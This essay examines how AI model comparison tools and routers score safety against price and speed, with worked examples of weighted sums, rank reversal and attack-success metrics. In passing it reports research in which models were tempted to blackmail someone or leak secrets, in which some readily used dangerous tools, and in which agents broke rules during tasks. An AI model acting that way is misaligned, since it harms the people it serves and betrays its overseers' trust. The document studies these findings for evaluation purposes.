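# Should safety be traded off against cost and speed when choosing an AI model?

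## How model comparison tools present safety, price and speed

Few organisations that build products on large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) train their own. Most pay a developer or a cloud provider for access, usually at a price per million tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Microsoft advertises more than 11,000 models in Foundry, its cloud platform for AI developers. Buyers narrow such a list with leaderboards, which are tables that rank models by test results, price and speed.

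Since 2025, some of these tables have also had a safety column. Safety here mostly means refusing to help with harm. A common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out, so a lower rate is safer. The new column raises the question of whether accepting a less safe model because it is cheaper is an ordinary purchasing decision, as accepting a slower one is.

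Several groups face the trade-off between safety, price and speed. In a company, application developers often pick a model, which a security or compliance team then has to approve. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes engineers waiting for that approval and "risk decisions becoming guesswork". RiskRubric.ai, a tool for the people who approve models, grades about 40 of them from A to F in six categories, including safety and privacy, but does not cover price or speed. Government agencies choose models under procurement rules that set in advance how they may compare bids. Some buyers leave the choice to a router, a program that reads each request and forwards it to one of several models.

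The study of decisions has terms for what all of these tools do. An attribute is a property on which a buyer compares options, such as a flat's rent, floor area or distance from work. A scalar is a single number, and treating something as a scalar means summing it up in one score, as a school does when it turns a year of essays and exams into one mark. Under a compensatory rule, good scores on some attributes can make up for a bad score on another, as when a diner accepts slow service because the food is cheap and good. Under a non-compensatory rule, some bad scores rule an option out regardless of its other scores, as when a diner with a peanut allergy turns down a dish with peanuts at any price.

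A leaderboard lists attributes in columns, and readers choose whether to apply a compensatory or non-compensatory rule to them. Some layouts, though, make one rule much easier to follow than another.

### Microsoft's Foundry leaderboards

Until June 2025 Microsoft ranked the models in Foundry on quality, cost and throughput, which is how fast a model produces text. That month Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, told the Financial Times that the company would add a safety ranking so that "people can just directly shop and understand" the models. The catalogue then held about 1,900 models, and the leaderboard seemed likely to influence which ones customers bought, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, told the same newspaper that safety rankings could help businesses narrow their options,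 but she thought trade-offs such as "Lower cost at what risk?" were the hard part.

Microsoft added safety leaderboards to Azure AI Foundry on 20 June. Liu (2025), in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, presented the feature as a way to make safety a "first-class criterion" beside the other three criteria. It includes a ranking of the safest models, five more rankings for particular concerns such as copyright violations and toxic content, and a chart that plots quality against safety. The safety figure is the attack success rate on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful test requests. The quality figure, between 0 and 1, is the model's average accuracy on eight public tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and similar skills. Liu recommended the safety ranking especially for regulated or high-risk fields such as healthcare, education and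 finance.

Liu also suggested two ways to read the quality–safety chart. A buyer can look for the safest model at a given level of quality, or for the highest-quality model that meets a safety threshold, meaning a minimum level of safety. The announcement lists the two together, but they can lead to different choices, as an example with four invented models shows.

| Model | Quality (0 to 1) | Attack success rate | Price per million tokens | Speed (tokens per second) |
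|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 9% | $12.00 | 60 |
| B | 0.87 | 4% | $8.00 | 80 |
| C | 0.80 | 1% | $10.00 | 50 |
| D | 0.86 | 20% | $0.50 | 200 |

Here, "at a given level" means "at that level or better". A buyer who requires quality of at least 0.80 and then picks the model with the lowest attack success rate chooses C. A buyer who requires an attack success rate of at most 5% and then picks the model with the highest quality chooses B. The two can agree if they adjust their thresholds. If the first buyer raises the minimum quality to 0.87, only A and B remain, and that buyer also chooses B because it is safer than A.

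The buyers' agreement depends on which models are available. If the developer withdraws B, the first buyer moves to A, the only remaining model with enough quality, and the attack success rate rises from 4% to 9%. The second buyer moves to C, which scores 0.07 lower than B on quality, and the attack success rate falls to 1%. Each rule has a different requirement that no other attribute can offset. The first buyer requires enough quality, and would still choose A if it carried out 60% of the harmful requests. The second sets a 5% limit on the attack success rate but gives no credit for going below it, which is why B beat C when both were available.

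Neither reading includes price or speed. Liu advised buyers to also consult the quality–cost chart to find the best trade-off among quality, safety and cost, but gave no rule for combining the two charts.

The instructions no longer include the two readings. The leaderboards were still in preview in May 2026 (Microsoft offers previews without a service guarantee and advises against using them for live products). In that month's user guide, Microsoft tells buyers that models closer to the top-right corner of a trade-off chart do well on both axes. That is a sensible hint, but a buyer who took it literally and ranked models by their closeness to the corner would be following a compensatory rule, because a better score on the horizontal axis would make up for a worse one on the vertical axis.

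The same guide describes a table that buyers can sort by any of the four attributes, a side-by-side view of up to three models, and a menu labelled "Compare quality against", with cost, throughput and safety as the choices. Quality is therefore always on one axis, and the guide mentions no chart of safety against price. Microsoft's *Compare models using the model leaderboard (preview) (classic)* describes an option for plotting other pairs in the older version of the portal. It also calls quality the most common criterion for selecting a model, followed by safety, cost and performance, but gives no figures to support that order.

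Microsoft advises buyers on its methodology page to consider safety scores "alongside quality scores", especially for customer-facing applications. That wording allows almost any rule for combining the two, so readers in a hurry will probably average them, although cautious readers will set a minimum safety score.

### Credo AI's Model Trust Scores

Credo AI sells software for AI governance, the work of deciding which AI systems an organisation may use and on what terms. Early in 2025 its customers kept asking whether it was all right to use DeepSeek R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model. The company responded with Model Trust Scores, a general method for choosing models in two stages. *Which Models Work Best for Your Enterprise AI Use Case* (Shattuck, 2025) introduced the method that March.

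The first stage rules out any model that fails one of what Credo AI calls non-negotiables, whatever its other merits. The white paper behind the tool groups these requirements mainly under infrastructure, security and legal terms. They include whether the model runs on the company's existing cloud service or its own servers, whether the supplier encrypts data and controls access to it, and whether the licence allows commercial use. In its example, Credo AI judged DeepSeek's own service unsuitable for many companies, however well the model performed, because the terms let DeepSeek train models on customers' data.

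Models that pass go on to what Shattuck calls "Tradeoff Analysis", where the buyer weighs capability, safety, affordability and speed against one another. A model that readily helps with fraud therefore loses points but isn't excluded, whereas the first stage excludes any model whose supplier wants to train on the customer's data.

Shattuck partly defends this, arguing that an overly restrictive model may be safe but too limited to be useful. The scores are meant to show how much extra effort a buyer would need to make a more capable model safe enough for their needs. On that view, the buyer can add the cost of filters and monitoring to each model's price and compare totals. The argument works only where those measures correct the safety shortfall.

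Another, practical reason is that most of the non-negotiables are yes-or-no facts, whereas safety is a graded score with no agreed pass mark. Credo AI leaves to future work the question of whether there are "safety thresholds below which no model should be deployed, regardless of capabilities", and says its present scores do not map onto such thresholds. A company can still set its own threshold, and Shattuck expects governance teams to use the rankings to rule out models that miss their requirements for risk, cost or performance.

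Credo AI also combines the four scores into an overall one, by a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, which the white paper uses and which a buyer may change, this means multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root:

overall score = (capability × safety × affordability × speed)^(1/4)

Credo AI prefers the geometric mean to an ordinary average for two reasons. First, it penalises imbalance. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. Second, a model that scores zero for either safety or capability scores zero overall, which the company argues is right for a model that is completely unsafe or completely incapable.

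The second property rules out a model for being unsafe only if its safety score is exactly zero. With equal weights and scores from 0 to 1, a model with 0.2 for safety and 0.9 for everything else scores about 0.62 overall, ahead of a model with 0.6 on all four. More generally, a model with half a rival's safety score can still match the rival's overall score by scoring twice as high on Credo AI's affordability scale. A zero for speed would also reduce the overall score to zero.

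A safety score of zero is also hard to get. In the white paper, Credo AI starts every model at an assumed safety score of 0.3 and adjusts it as test results come in, so even a model that failed every test would probably score above zero. Above zero, strong scores in other areas can offset a weak safety score, but the overall score is penalized heavily when the scores are uneven.

Buyers do not have to use the overall score. Where safety matters less, Credo AI suggests a chart of capability against cost, on which DeepSeek R1 stood out in 2025 as both capable and very cheap. A buyer who looked only at that chart would miss R1's poor results on the safety tests, which the same white paper reports. Credo AI does not claim that safety always requires a tradeoff. It found that newer models were at once more capable, safer and more affordable, and it notes that one model may occasionally lead on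 both capability and safety, though that model is unlikely to also be the cheapest or fastest.

In *Introducing Credo AI Labs*, Eisenberg (2025) kept the tool's four attributes but changed how it treats missing test results. The version in the white paper marked down models with few results, on the suspicion that developers publish only the good ones. Eisenberg reasoned that independent testers now do much of the testing, so a missing result more often means that a test hasn't been run yet than that a developer is hiding a bad score. The revised tool fills each gap with an estimate from similar models and shows a confidence score beside the result. A model that nobody has tested for safety may therefore get a respectable safety score, and buyers have to look at the confidence score to notice. In March 2026, Credo AI's *Where Governance Moves at the Speed of AI* still listed Model Trust Scores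 as an experiment that might never become a product, so the tool's direct influence on purchases is probably small. The tool is more interesting for its design, which reflects an opinion about which requirements can be relaxed.

### Routers

With both of these tools, a person makes the final decision. A router makes it thousands of times a day without human review, so its rule has to be explicit. The router in Foundry estimates how well each available model would handle a request, then applies one of three modes, according to Microsoft's June 2026 documentation. Balanced mode, the default, picks the most cost-effective model among those within roughly 1 to 2% of the best expected quality. Cost mode widens that range to 5 or 6%, and Quality mode ignores cost.

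Suppose the expected quality of the four invented models on some request matched the table. Quality mode and Balanced mode would both choose A, since no other model comes within 2% of it. Cost mode would also consider B and D, and would choose D, which costs fifty cents and has an attack success rate of 20%. No mode would choose B or C, the two safest models. The rule has no term for safety, so a model's safety doesn't affect whether it is chosen. Microsoft's catalogue entry listing newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 has the same three modes.

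A buyer can also account for safety by restricting the router to a subset of models. Microsoft recommends using this subset as a "compliance gate", in which the security team approves certain models and the router trades off quality and cost among only those. This is the same two-stage design as Credo AI's, except that the security team can include safety in the first stage.

The default setting has no such gate. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Microsoft added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family to the router's pool and removed four older models, and that customers on the default setting received the change automatically. In the article, the cloud engineer Christos Panagiotidis warned that a new model can behave differently in many ways even though the interface stays the same, including in which requests it refuses. A buyer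 who checked every safety score before signing up may therefore be using models whose scores it has never seen. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, which allows an audit afterwards.

### Three questions in one

Whether model comparisons should present safety as a number alongside price and speed involves three questions that have to be answered separately. One is whether a single figure can represent something as varied as safety without losing too much information.

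Even if a number can measure safety, it might still be wrong to let a low price make up for a bad score. Blood alcohol level is a good measure, and no court excuses a high one because the driver had a clean licence and was making a short journey. A rule for combining safety with price and speed therefore raises a separate question of whether other merits can make up for a shortfall in safety and, if so, how large a shortfall and at what rate.

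Bird expected customers to consider the safety ranking when choosing a model, but they might just as easily ignore it, or look at it and buy the cheaper model anyway. Showing a safety score beside a price might even encourage buyers to trade safety off against price when they would otherwise have treated safety as a fixed requirement.

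## Can safety be summed up in one number?

Whoever computes a safety score decides how much each kind of harm counts before a buyer compares that score with price. The formula determines how far a good result on one harm offsets a bad result on another, so two models can get the same score while failing in very different ways.

### What Microsoft's score adds together

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) designed HarmBench, the test behind Microsoft's attack success rates, to compare methods of tricking language models into dropping their refusals. The text part of the test has 400 requests that break laws or widely held norms. Half are standard requests, which need no background. Another 100 are contextual requests, which come with supporting material. One of these gives a profile of a first-time voter and asks the model to persuade her that one party is stuffing ballot boxes. The last 100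 requests ask for copyrighted text.

The attack success rate on Microsoft's leaderboard measures how often a model helps with harmful requests that are stated plainly, without any attack techniques. Microsoft switches off its own content filters for the test, so a customer who keeps them on may get a safer service than the leaderboard suggests.

Liu wrote that Microsoft combines the rates for the three groups into one figure, but did not give the weights. The weights matter because the groups differ in size. There are half as many copyright requests as standard ones, so if each group counts for a third, reproducing a protected passage counts against a model twice as much as answering a standard request about a chemical weapon. If every request has the same weight, the two failures count equally.

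Three more invented models show how much this choice matters. The first three columns of figures give the share of requests in each group that each model carries out.

| Model | Standard | Contextual | Copyright | Average over groups | Average over requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| F | 0% | 0% | 30% | 10% | 7.5% |
| G | 30% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 15% |

Averaged over groups, all three models score 10%, so a buyer who saw only that figure would choose among them on price. But F fails on nearly a third of copyright requests and refuses all the others, which might rule it out for a publisher but matter little to a bank. G respects copyright but carries out 30% of the standard requests, which include requests about weapons and cybercrime. Averaging over requests instead ranks F first and G last for the same behaviour. Averaging over groups is a compensatory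 rule, because one percentage point on copyright makes up for one percentage point on standard requests. This trade-off happens within the safety score, before price is considered.

Microsoft warns that no single open-source test can represent the full safety of a system, that many tests are saturated (nearly every model passes them), and that some are poorly matched to the risk they are supposed to measure. Scores can therefore overestimate or underestimate safety in real use. Liu added that HarmBench covers a limited set of harmful topics but can still show broad trends.

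Data can partly answer whether the three groups belong in one score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the HarmBench results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. If the results reflected a single tendency to refuse harmful requests, one number per model and the difficulty of each request should be enough to predict what the model refuses. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. Three numbers per model, one for each group, predicted the hidden results clearly better than one, with an error of 0.258 compared with 0.322 for the best single-number version.

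Models' tendencies on standard and contextual requests correlated at 0.79 (where 1 is a perfect match), but their tendencies on copyright requests correlated at only 0.45 with the standard group and 0.60 with the contextual one. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training, which has little to do with recognising a dangerous request. HELM uses language models to grade answers, whereas Microsoft uses HarmBench's own graders, so the exact figures may not apply to Microsoft's leaderboard. Stewart and colleagues also accept that a composite score can still rank overall safety, which is enough for some purposes. However, it can't show that one model is safer than another on any particular harm.

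### Rare disasters and frequent slips

An attack success rate counts failures without grading how bad each one is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to include both. They study agents, which are models that act through software tools, for example by changing a booking or deleting a file. By safety they mean something narrower than Microsoft does, namely how much damage an agent causes while doing a legitimate job. Their formula is:

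safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

A violation is a broken rule, such as charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. A language model reads the record of each task and grades the severity of any violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the worst counts. Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page shows that, in an earlier round of results, Haiku broke a rule in 33.1% of its runs as an airline's customer service agent, with an average severity of 0.581. Its safety score was therefore 1 − 0.331 × 0.581, or 0.808.

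Rabanser and colleagues also compute an overall reliability score, but they leave safety out of it. The score averages an agent's consistency, its robustness to disruptions such as rephrased instructions, and how well its stated confidence predicts its success. They argue that safety violations are a "tail phenomenon", meaning that most of the danger lies in a few rare events. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look excellent in an average. They therefore treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint, though they plan to look for a principled way to include safety in the overall score.

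The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer service and general research tasks. The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones. In customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and high-severity violations were rare. In the final results, on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, safety scores range from 0.77 to 1.00, and 14 of the 15 agents score at least 0.90. The agent ranked second for overall reliability kept every rule in 94% of tasks. Its violations were slightly above medium severity on average, but it still scored 0.97 for safety.

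Keeping safety out of the overall score stops a consistent agent from making up for a dangerous one. But the safety score has the same problem inside it, because it multiplies frequency by severity. Suppose that one agent commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks and another commits a low-severity violation in 4%:

- rare and grave: 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99
- frequent and mild: 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99

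The catastrophe-prone agent in Rabanser and colleagues' own example would score 0.99. The severity scale makes this worse. Its top grade, which covers destroyed data and compromised systems, counts only four times as much as the bottom one, so an agent that wipes a company's database loses as many points as one that makes minor mistakes in four tasks.

Such ties also occur in practice. In an earlier set of 13 agents, Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives two agents the same safety score of 0.93, although one broke rules in 14% of runs with an average severity of 0.50 and the other in 12% with an average severity of 0.60. On the research tasks, Princeton's *Safety on GAIA* shows an agent whose violations averaged 0.67 in severity but were so rare that its safety score rounds to 1.00.

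Multiplying probability by severity is the classical way to measure risk, and it is sensible for losses that a buyer can add up and pay for. An airline that refunds $100 too much once loses the same amount as one that refunds $25 too much four times. The formula is harder to defend when a single failure could close the business or injure somebody. Raising the top weight from 1 to 1,000 would help by making a catastrophe count as much as 4,000 minor slips, but the score would then depend almost entirely on how well anyone can estimate how often very rare events happen.

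### Averages and worst cases

Another option is to score a model by its worst behaviour instead of its average behaviour. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a public dashboard that lets users switch between the two. It covers the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI puts first: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation. The team took 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks, rewrote each in several ways, and placed it in a simulated workplace with documents and time pressure. The average view counts every version of an item, while the worst-case view counts only the version on which the model did worst.

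All 18 models lost between 14.8 and 36.6 points out of 100 in the worst-case view. Some of the results were:

| Model | Average | Worst case | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3 | 30.8 | 29.5 |

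Llama, Gemma and Qwen are practically tied on average, but Llama falls more than 13 points behind the other two in the worst case. Most of the ranking stays the same, though. The top three and bottom five models are the same by either measure, and the changes in between are mostly swaps between neighbours. The choice of measure matters much more to a buyer who wants a minimum score, because thirteen of the models score above 70 on average but only two do in the worst case.

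Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that fails one version in ten at random scores 90 on average, but with five versions of each item it passes all five only 59% of the time. Some rewrites also changed the request. In a check of 96 samples, a human rater found that 83% of the new versions kept the original harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did. A gap between the two scores therefore doesn't prove that a model has hidden dangerous behavior, though a gap as wide as Llama's suggests that its refusals depend heavily on wording.

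Whether the average or the worst case is more useful to a buyer depends on who will use the model. Someone who wants help with an attack can rephrase the request until one version works, so the worst case is the better guide to deliberate misuse. Ordinary customers don't search for wording that makes the model fail, so for them the average is closer to what will happen.

Even the worst-case view is an average, because Emmerson and colleagues take the lowest score for each item and then average those scores. A model that helps with one biological weapon request in every version loses very little, because that request is only one of 1,188 items. A stricter rule, reporting only the worst group of requests, would give E a rate of 10% and both F and G 30%. This would separate E from the other two, but F's copyright problem would count the same as G's willingness to carry out the standard requests.

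### What the tests can measure

All of these formulas require an estimate of how often a model fails, and the tests are often too small to provide one. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent did every task five times, for a total of 130 runs. If an agent caused a disaster in 1% of runs, and the runs were independent, it would have a 27% chance of finishing all 130 without one. An agent that caused no disasters in 130 runs could have a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a disaster. For comparison, Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

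HarmBench similarly has few requests about the most serious harms. Stewart and colleagues counted 56 about chemical and biological harm, compared with 100 about copyright. Even if those 56 were a random sample, a model that refused them all could still help with about 5% of others like them. Many tests also no longer distinguish between models. Three of the four HELM Safety datasets that test refusal had average pass rates of 92 to 94%, so a ranking based on them would depend on a few requests.

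The other measurement problem is that a safety test may partly measure how capable a model is. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with scores for general capability. But *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models resort to dangerous tools, found that this tendency was largely unrelated to capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models it compared and also among the most prone to misbehave, while Claude 4 Sonnet was capable and much less prone to misbehave. Mazeika and colleagues also found in 2024 that bigger models resisted attacks no better than smaller ones.

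These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the results depend on what each test rewards. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several agent-safety tests on up to 22 models. In one test, models read records of an agent's actions and decide which were unsafe. Accuracy across unsafe and harmless records correlated at 0.71 with a general knowledge test, as one would expect, since spotting danger takes understanding. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16 with that test. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak secrets, more capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but this shrank to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40.

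A model can also score as safe because it lacks capability. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks, and an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues could compare across three tests, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score but the second-lowest score on a hard science exam. It also came last at recognising harmless records. Small samples of models also mislead. Across seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two kinds of safety, which looked like a strong trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

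For a buyer who compares quality with safety, any overlap means counting capability twice, once in each column. Emmerson and colleagues go the opposite way and let users count capability against a model, on the grounds that a capable model can do more damage. Their formula multiplies safety by a measure of incapability:

score = safety^(1−w) × (100 − capability)^w

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user sets with a slider. At w = 0.5, a model with 90 for safety and 60 for capability scores 60, while a model with 60 for safety and 10 for capability scores 73. The model with the lower safety score ranks higher because it is too weak to do much harm. That ranking may be right for a regulator who worries about weapons, but a company that needs a careful assistant would find it useless.

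### The case for summarising anyway

The usual reply to these objections is that a buyer has to choose something. Liu likewise notes that selecting a model "often involves compromise across multiple criteria". Anyone who picks F over G has judged a copyright problem to be the less serious one, even if they never gave it a numerical weight. A committee that goes by its overall impression still weighs the criteria, but outsiders can't check how. A published formula at least lets people see the weights and argue about them.

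The reply is right that some weighing is unavoidable, but that doesn't show that every choice between models relies on an average. Some choices need no weights, because one model does at least as well as the other on every kind of harm and better on some. A buyer who can rank ten models can also number them from one to ten afterwards, even if the ranking didn't come from an average. Someone might prefer F to G however often F reproduced copyrighted text, and no fixed weights for copyright and weapons failures would describe that preference at every possible failure rate.

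A shared score also applies the same weights to buyers who need different ones, and readers may not notice what it leaves out. When Emmerson and colleagues let 21 people explore their dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small and participants rated their own understanding, so the true figure could be even lower. Microsoft's separate rankings for standard, contextual and copyright requests partly address the weighting problem, because a buyer who disagrees with the overall figure can weight the three rates differently.

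## Weighted sums: how a low price can make up for poor safety

A buyer who has settled on one figure for safety still has to combine it with price and speed, and the usual method is a weighted sum. The buyer scores each model on each attribute, multiplies every score by a weight, and adds the results:

overall score = w₁ × safety + w₂ × price + w₃ × speed

The weights normally add up to 1. A higher score is better on every attribute, so a cheap model gets a high score for price. Kujawski (2003), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, gives the grade point average used in American schools as a familiar example of this compensatory rule.

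Several tools for choosing language models use this formula. *HugSelect* (Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues, 2026) uses it to rank 71,274 models from Hugging Face, an online model library. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for high-stakes fields, adds up weighted quality scores and subtracts weighted cost and response time. *LIDSA* (2026) gives response time twice the weight of safety when scoring language models for a system that directs self-driving cars through junctions without traffic lights.

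### When adding is justified

A weighted sum is valid only if the rate at which the buyer would trade any two attributes doesn't depend on the level of a third. Decision analysts call this condition mutual preferential independence. For example, a buyer who would pay $2 more for a safe model that answers one second faster must be willing to pay the same $2 for that speedup in an unsafe model.

Buyers rarely know whether their preferences meet this condition, but one sign that they don't is answering "it depends" when asked to compare two attributes. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, tells analysts to watch for this answer. The guide's usual remedy is to redefine the attributes until the comparison no longer depends on anything else.

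With language models, the value of extra safety often depends on capability. A capable model can do more damage, so a sensible buyer would pay more to make it safer than to make a weak model safer. A weighted sum of safety, price and capability can't represent this, because it gives the same improvement in safety the same value at every level of capability. The example below avoids the problem by comparing equally capable models.

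### Three models

The three models are invented, and the letters no longer refer to the models in the earlier tables. To add percentages, dollars and seconds, the buyer first has to put them on a common scale. A common method gives the worst model on the list 0 and the best 1, and places the others in proportion:

score = (worst value − model's value) / (worst value − best value)

B's safety score, for instance, is (30 − 6) / (30 − 2), or 0.86.

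| Model | Attack success rate | Price per million tokens | Response time | Safety score | Price score | Speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | $10 | 4 s | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 6% | $4 | 2 s | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 30% | $1 | 1 s | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With equal weights, B scores highest at 0.73, followed by C at 0.67 and A at 0.33. With weights of 0.2 for safety and 0.4 each for price and speed, C scores highest at 0.80, although it carries out harmful requests five times as often as B.

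A, the safest model, wins only if safety gets more than 82% of the weight. It leads B by 0.14 on safety and trails by 0.67 on both price and speed, so it beats B only if 0.14 × w is greater than 0.67 × (1 − w), where w is the weight on safety. C wins when w is below 28%, and B wins in between. How the buyer divides the remaining weight between price and speed makes no difference in this example, because each model has the same score for both.

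These weights are easier to judge in dollars. With equal weights, the full range of attack success rates on the list (28 percentage points) counts as much as the full range of prices ($9 per million tokens). One percentage point is worth $9/28, or about $0.32 per million tokens. This is the trade-off rate, the amount of one attribute that counts as much as one unit of another. A company that uses a billion tokens a month would pay about $320 a month for each point. Similarly, three seconds count as much as $9, so a second is worth $3.

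The models can then be compared in dollars. Moving from C to B lowers the attack success rate by 24 points, which is worth $7.71. It also adds $3 to the price and a second of waiting, valued at another $3, so B is the better deal at a total of $6. Moving from B to A lowers the rate by only 4 points, worth $1.29, and adds $12 in price and waiting. With the second set of weights, a point is worth half as much, so the 24 points between C and B are worth $3.86, which is less than the $6.

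Using a straight-line scale also means assuming that a drop from 30% to 29% is worth as much as a drop from 3% to 2%. A buyer might instead think that each halving of the rate is worth the same. On that scale, B scores 0.59 for safety, and with equal weights C beats B by 0.67 to 0.64. The Government Analysis Function lets analysts draw a curve for each attribute, and the curve is more accurate if they ask the buyer about several points along it.

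### How a fourth model changes the winner

Suppose a fourth model, D, is added to the list. Like C, it costs $1 and answers in one second, but it carries out 86% of harmful requests. Nobody should choose D, since C is much safer at the same price and speed. The buyer keeps equal weights and recalculates.

| Model | Safety score without D | Safety score with D | Total without D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
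| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| D | – | 0.00 | – | 0.67 |

C now wins, although A, B, C and the buyer's weights haven't changed. Adding D widened the range of attack success rates from 28 points to 84. Safety still has a third of the weight, but that weight is now spread over three times as many points, so each point counts for a third as much. The trade-off rate falls from $0.32 to $0.11 per point. At that rate, B's 24-point safety advantage over C is worth only $2.57, less than B's extra $6 in price and waiting time.

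Decision analysts have known about this problem for decades and call it rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) describes a classic case in the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method that scores options by comparing them in pairs. The first option initially leads the second by 0.60 to 0.40. When a clearly inferior third option is added, the method rescales all the scores, and the second option leads the first by 0.50 to 0.45. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, likewise traces reversals in a supplier-selection example to the rescaling step.

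Rankings also reverse outside software. Kujawski describes the women's figure skating at the 2002 Winter Olympics, where Michelle Kwan was ahead of Sarah Hughes until Irina Slutskaya skated, and Hughes then won the gold medal.

A reversal may not always be a mistake. According to *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023), some type of reversal occurs in virtually every method of this kind, and its implications are still "highly debated". A new option can carry information. If D's arrival taught the buyer that harmful requests were easier to fulfil elsewhere than they had thought, they might reasonably care less about C's record. But here the arithmetic cuts the value of safety by two thirds when D arrives, even though nobody has learned anything about the harm. The arithmetic also gives developers a way to cheat, since the company that sells C could win the contract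 by listing a terrible model beside it.

One precaution is to remove, before rescaling, any model that another model matches or beats on every criterion. Siraj and Barbati (2026) do this in *When Is Smaller Greener?* when they choose models for AI agents by energy, cost and time. This precaution would remove D. But if D cost $0.90 instead of $1, it would be the cheapest model on the list, so it would stay, and C would still beat B by 0.89 to 0.76.

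Siraj and Barbati acknowledge that their weights refer to the range of values among the remaining candidates, so the same weights can express different trade-offs for different tasks. In their worked example, three models take 219, 230 and 560 seconds to complete a task, and the middle one scores 0.97 for time. If the slowest model were removed, the middle one would score 0, although it is only 11 seconds slower than the fastest.

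They also try every combination of weights, in steps of 0.01, to see how much a recommendation depends on the weights. In the same check on the invented models, B ranks first for about half of all combinations when D is left out, and for about a fifth when D is included.

### Compensatory masking

In the example, C wins because the safety weight is low or the scale is stretched. Lonkar (2026) proves in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that no weight, however high, solves the problem. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, where an average over all the text can hide one disastrous error. A program that reads 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 makes the amount ten times too large but gets only a few characters wrong on a page of thousands.

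The result, which Lonkar calls compensatory masking, applies to any weighted sum of at least two attributes, with scores from 0 to 1 and positive weights that add up to 1. Whichever attribute is treated as critical, there are two possible systems where the one with the worse score on that attribute has the better total.

The proof constructs them. Let w be the weight of the critical attribute.

1. System X scores 0 on the critical attribute and 1 on everything else. Its total is 1 − w.
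2. System Y has the same score, b, on every attribute. Its total is b.
3. Since w is less than 1, there is room to choose a b that is above 0 and below 1 − w.
4. X then has the higher total, although it scores 0 on the critical attribute and Y scores more than 0.

If safety has 90% of the weight, X still gets 0.10 for being perfect at everything else, so it beats a system that scores 0.05 on everything. Credo AI's geometric mean also lets high scores elsewhere make up for poor safety, as long as the safety score is above zero.

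Y is a weak system, and a buyer may never face such a choice. It is more practical to calculate how much weight safety needs to guarantee that the safer of two models wins. If that model leads by a gap g on safety, its advantage is w × g, and the most it could lose on everything else is 1 − w. It is certain to win only if w is greater than 1 / (1 + g). For a gap of 1, from worst to best, the weight must exceed 50%. For a gap of 0.5 it must exceed 67%, and for a gap of 0.1 it must exceed 91%. As the gap shrinks, the required weight approaches 100%, at which point price and speed no longer count.

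With equal weights, B beats A even though A is safer. That result isn't necessarily wrong, since plenty of buyers would accept an attack success rate of 6% instead of 2% to save $6 and two seconds. But the proposition does mean that a high total can't be read as evidence that a model is safe. Lonkar likewise concludes that a total may rank systems that already meet the safety requirement but should not decide whether they meet it.

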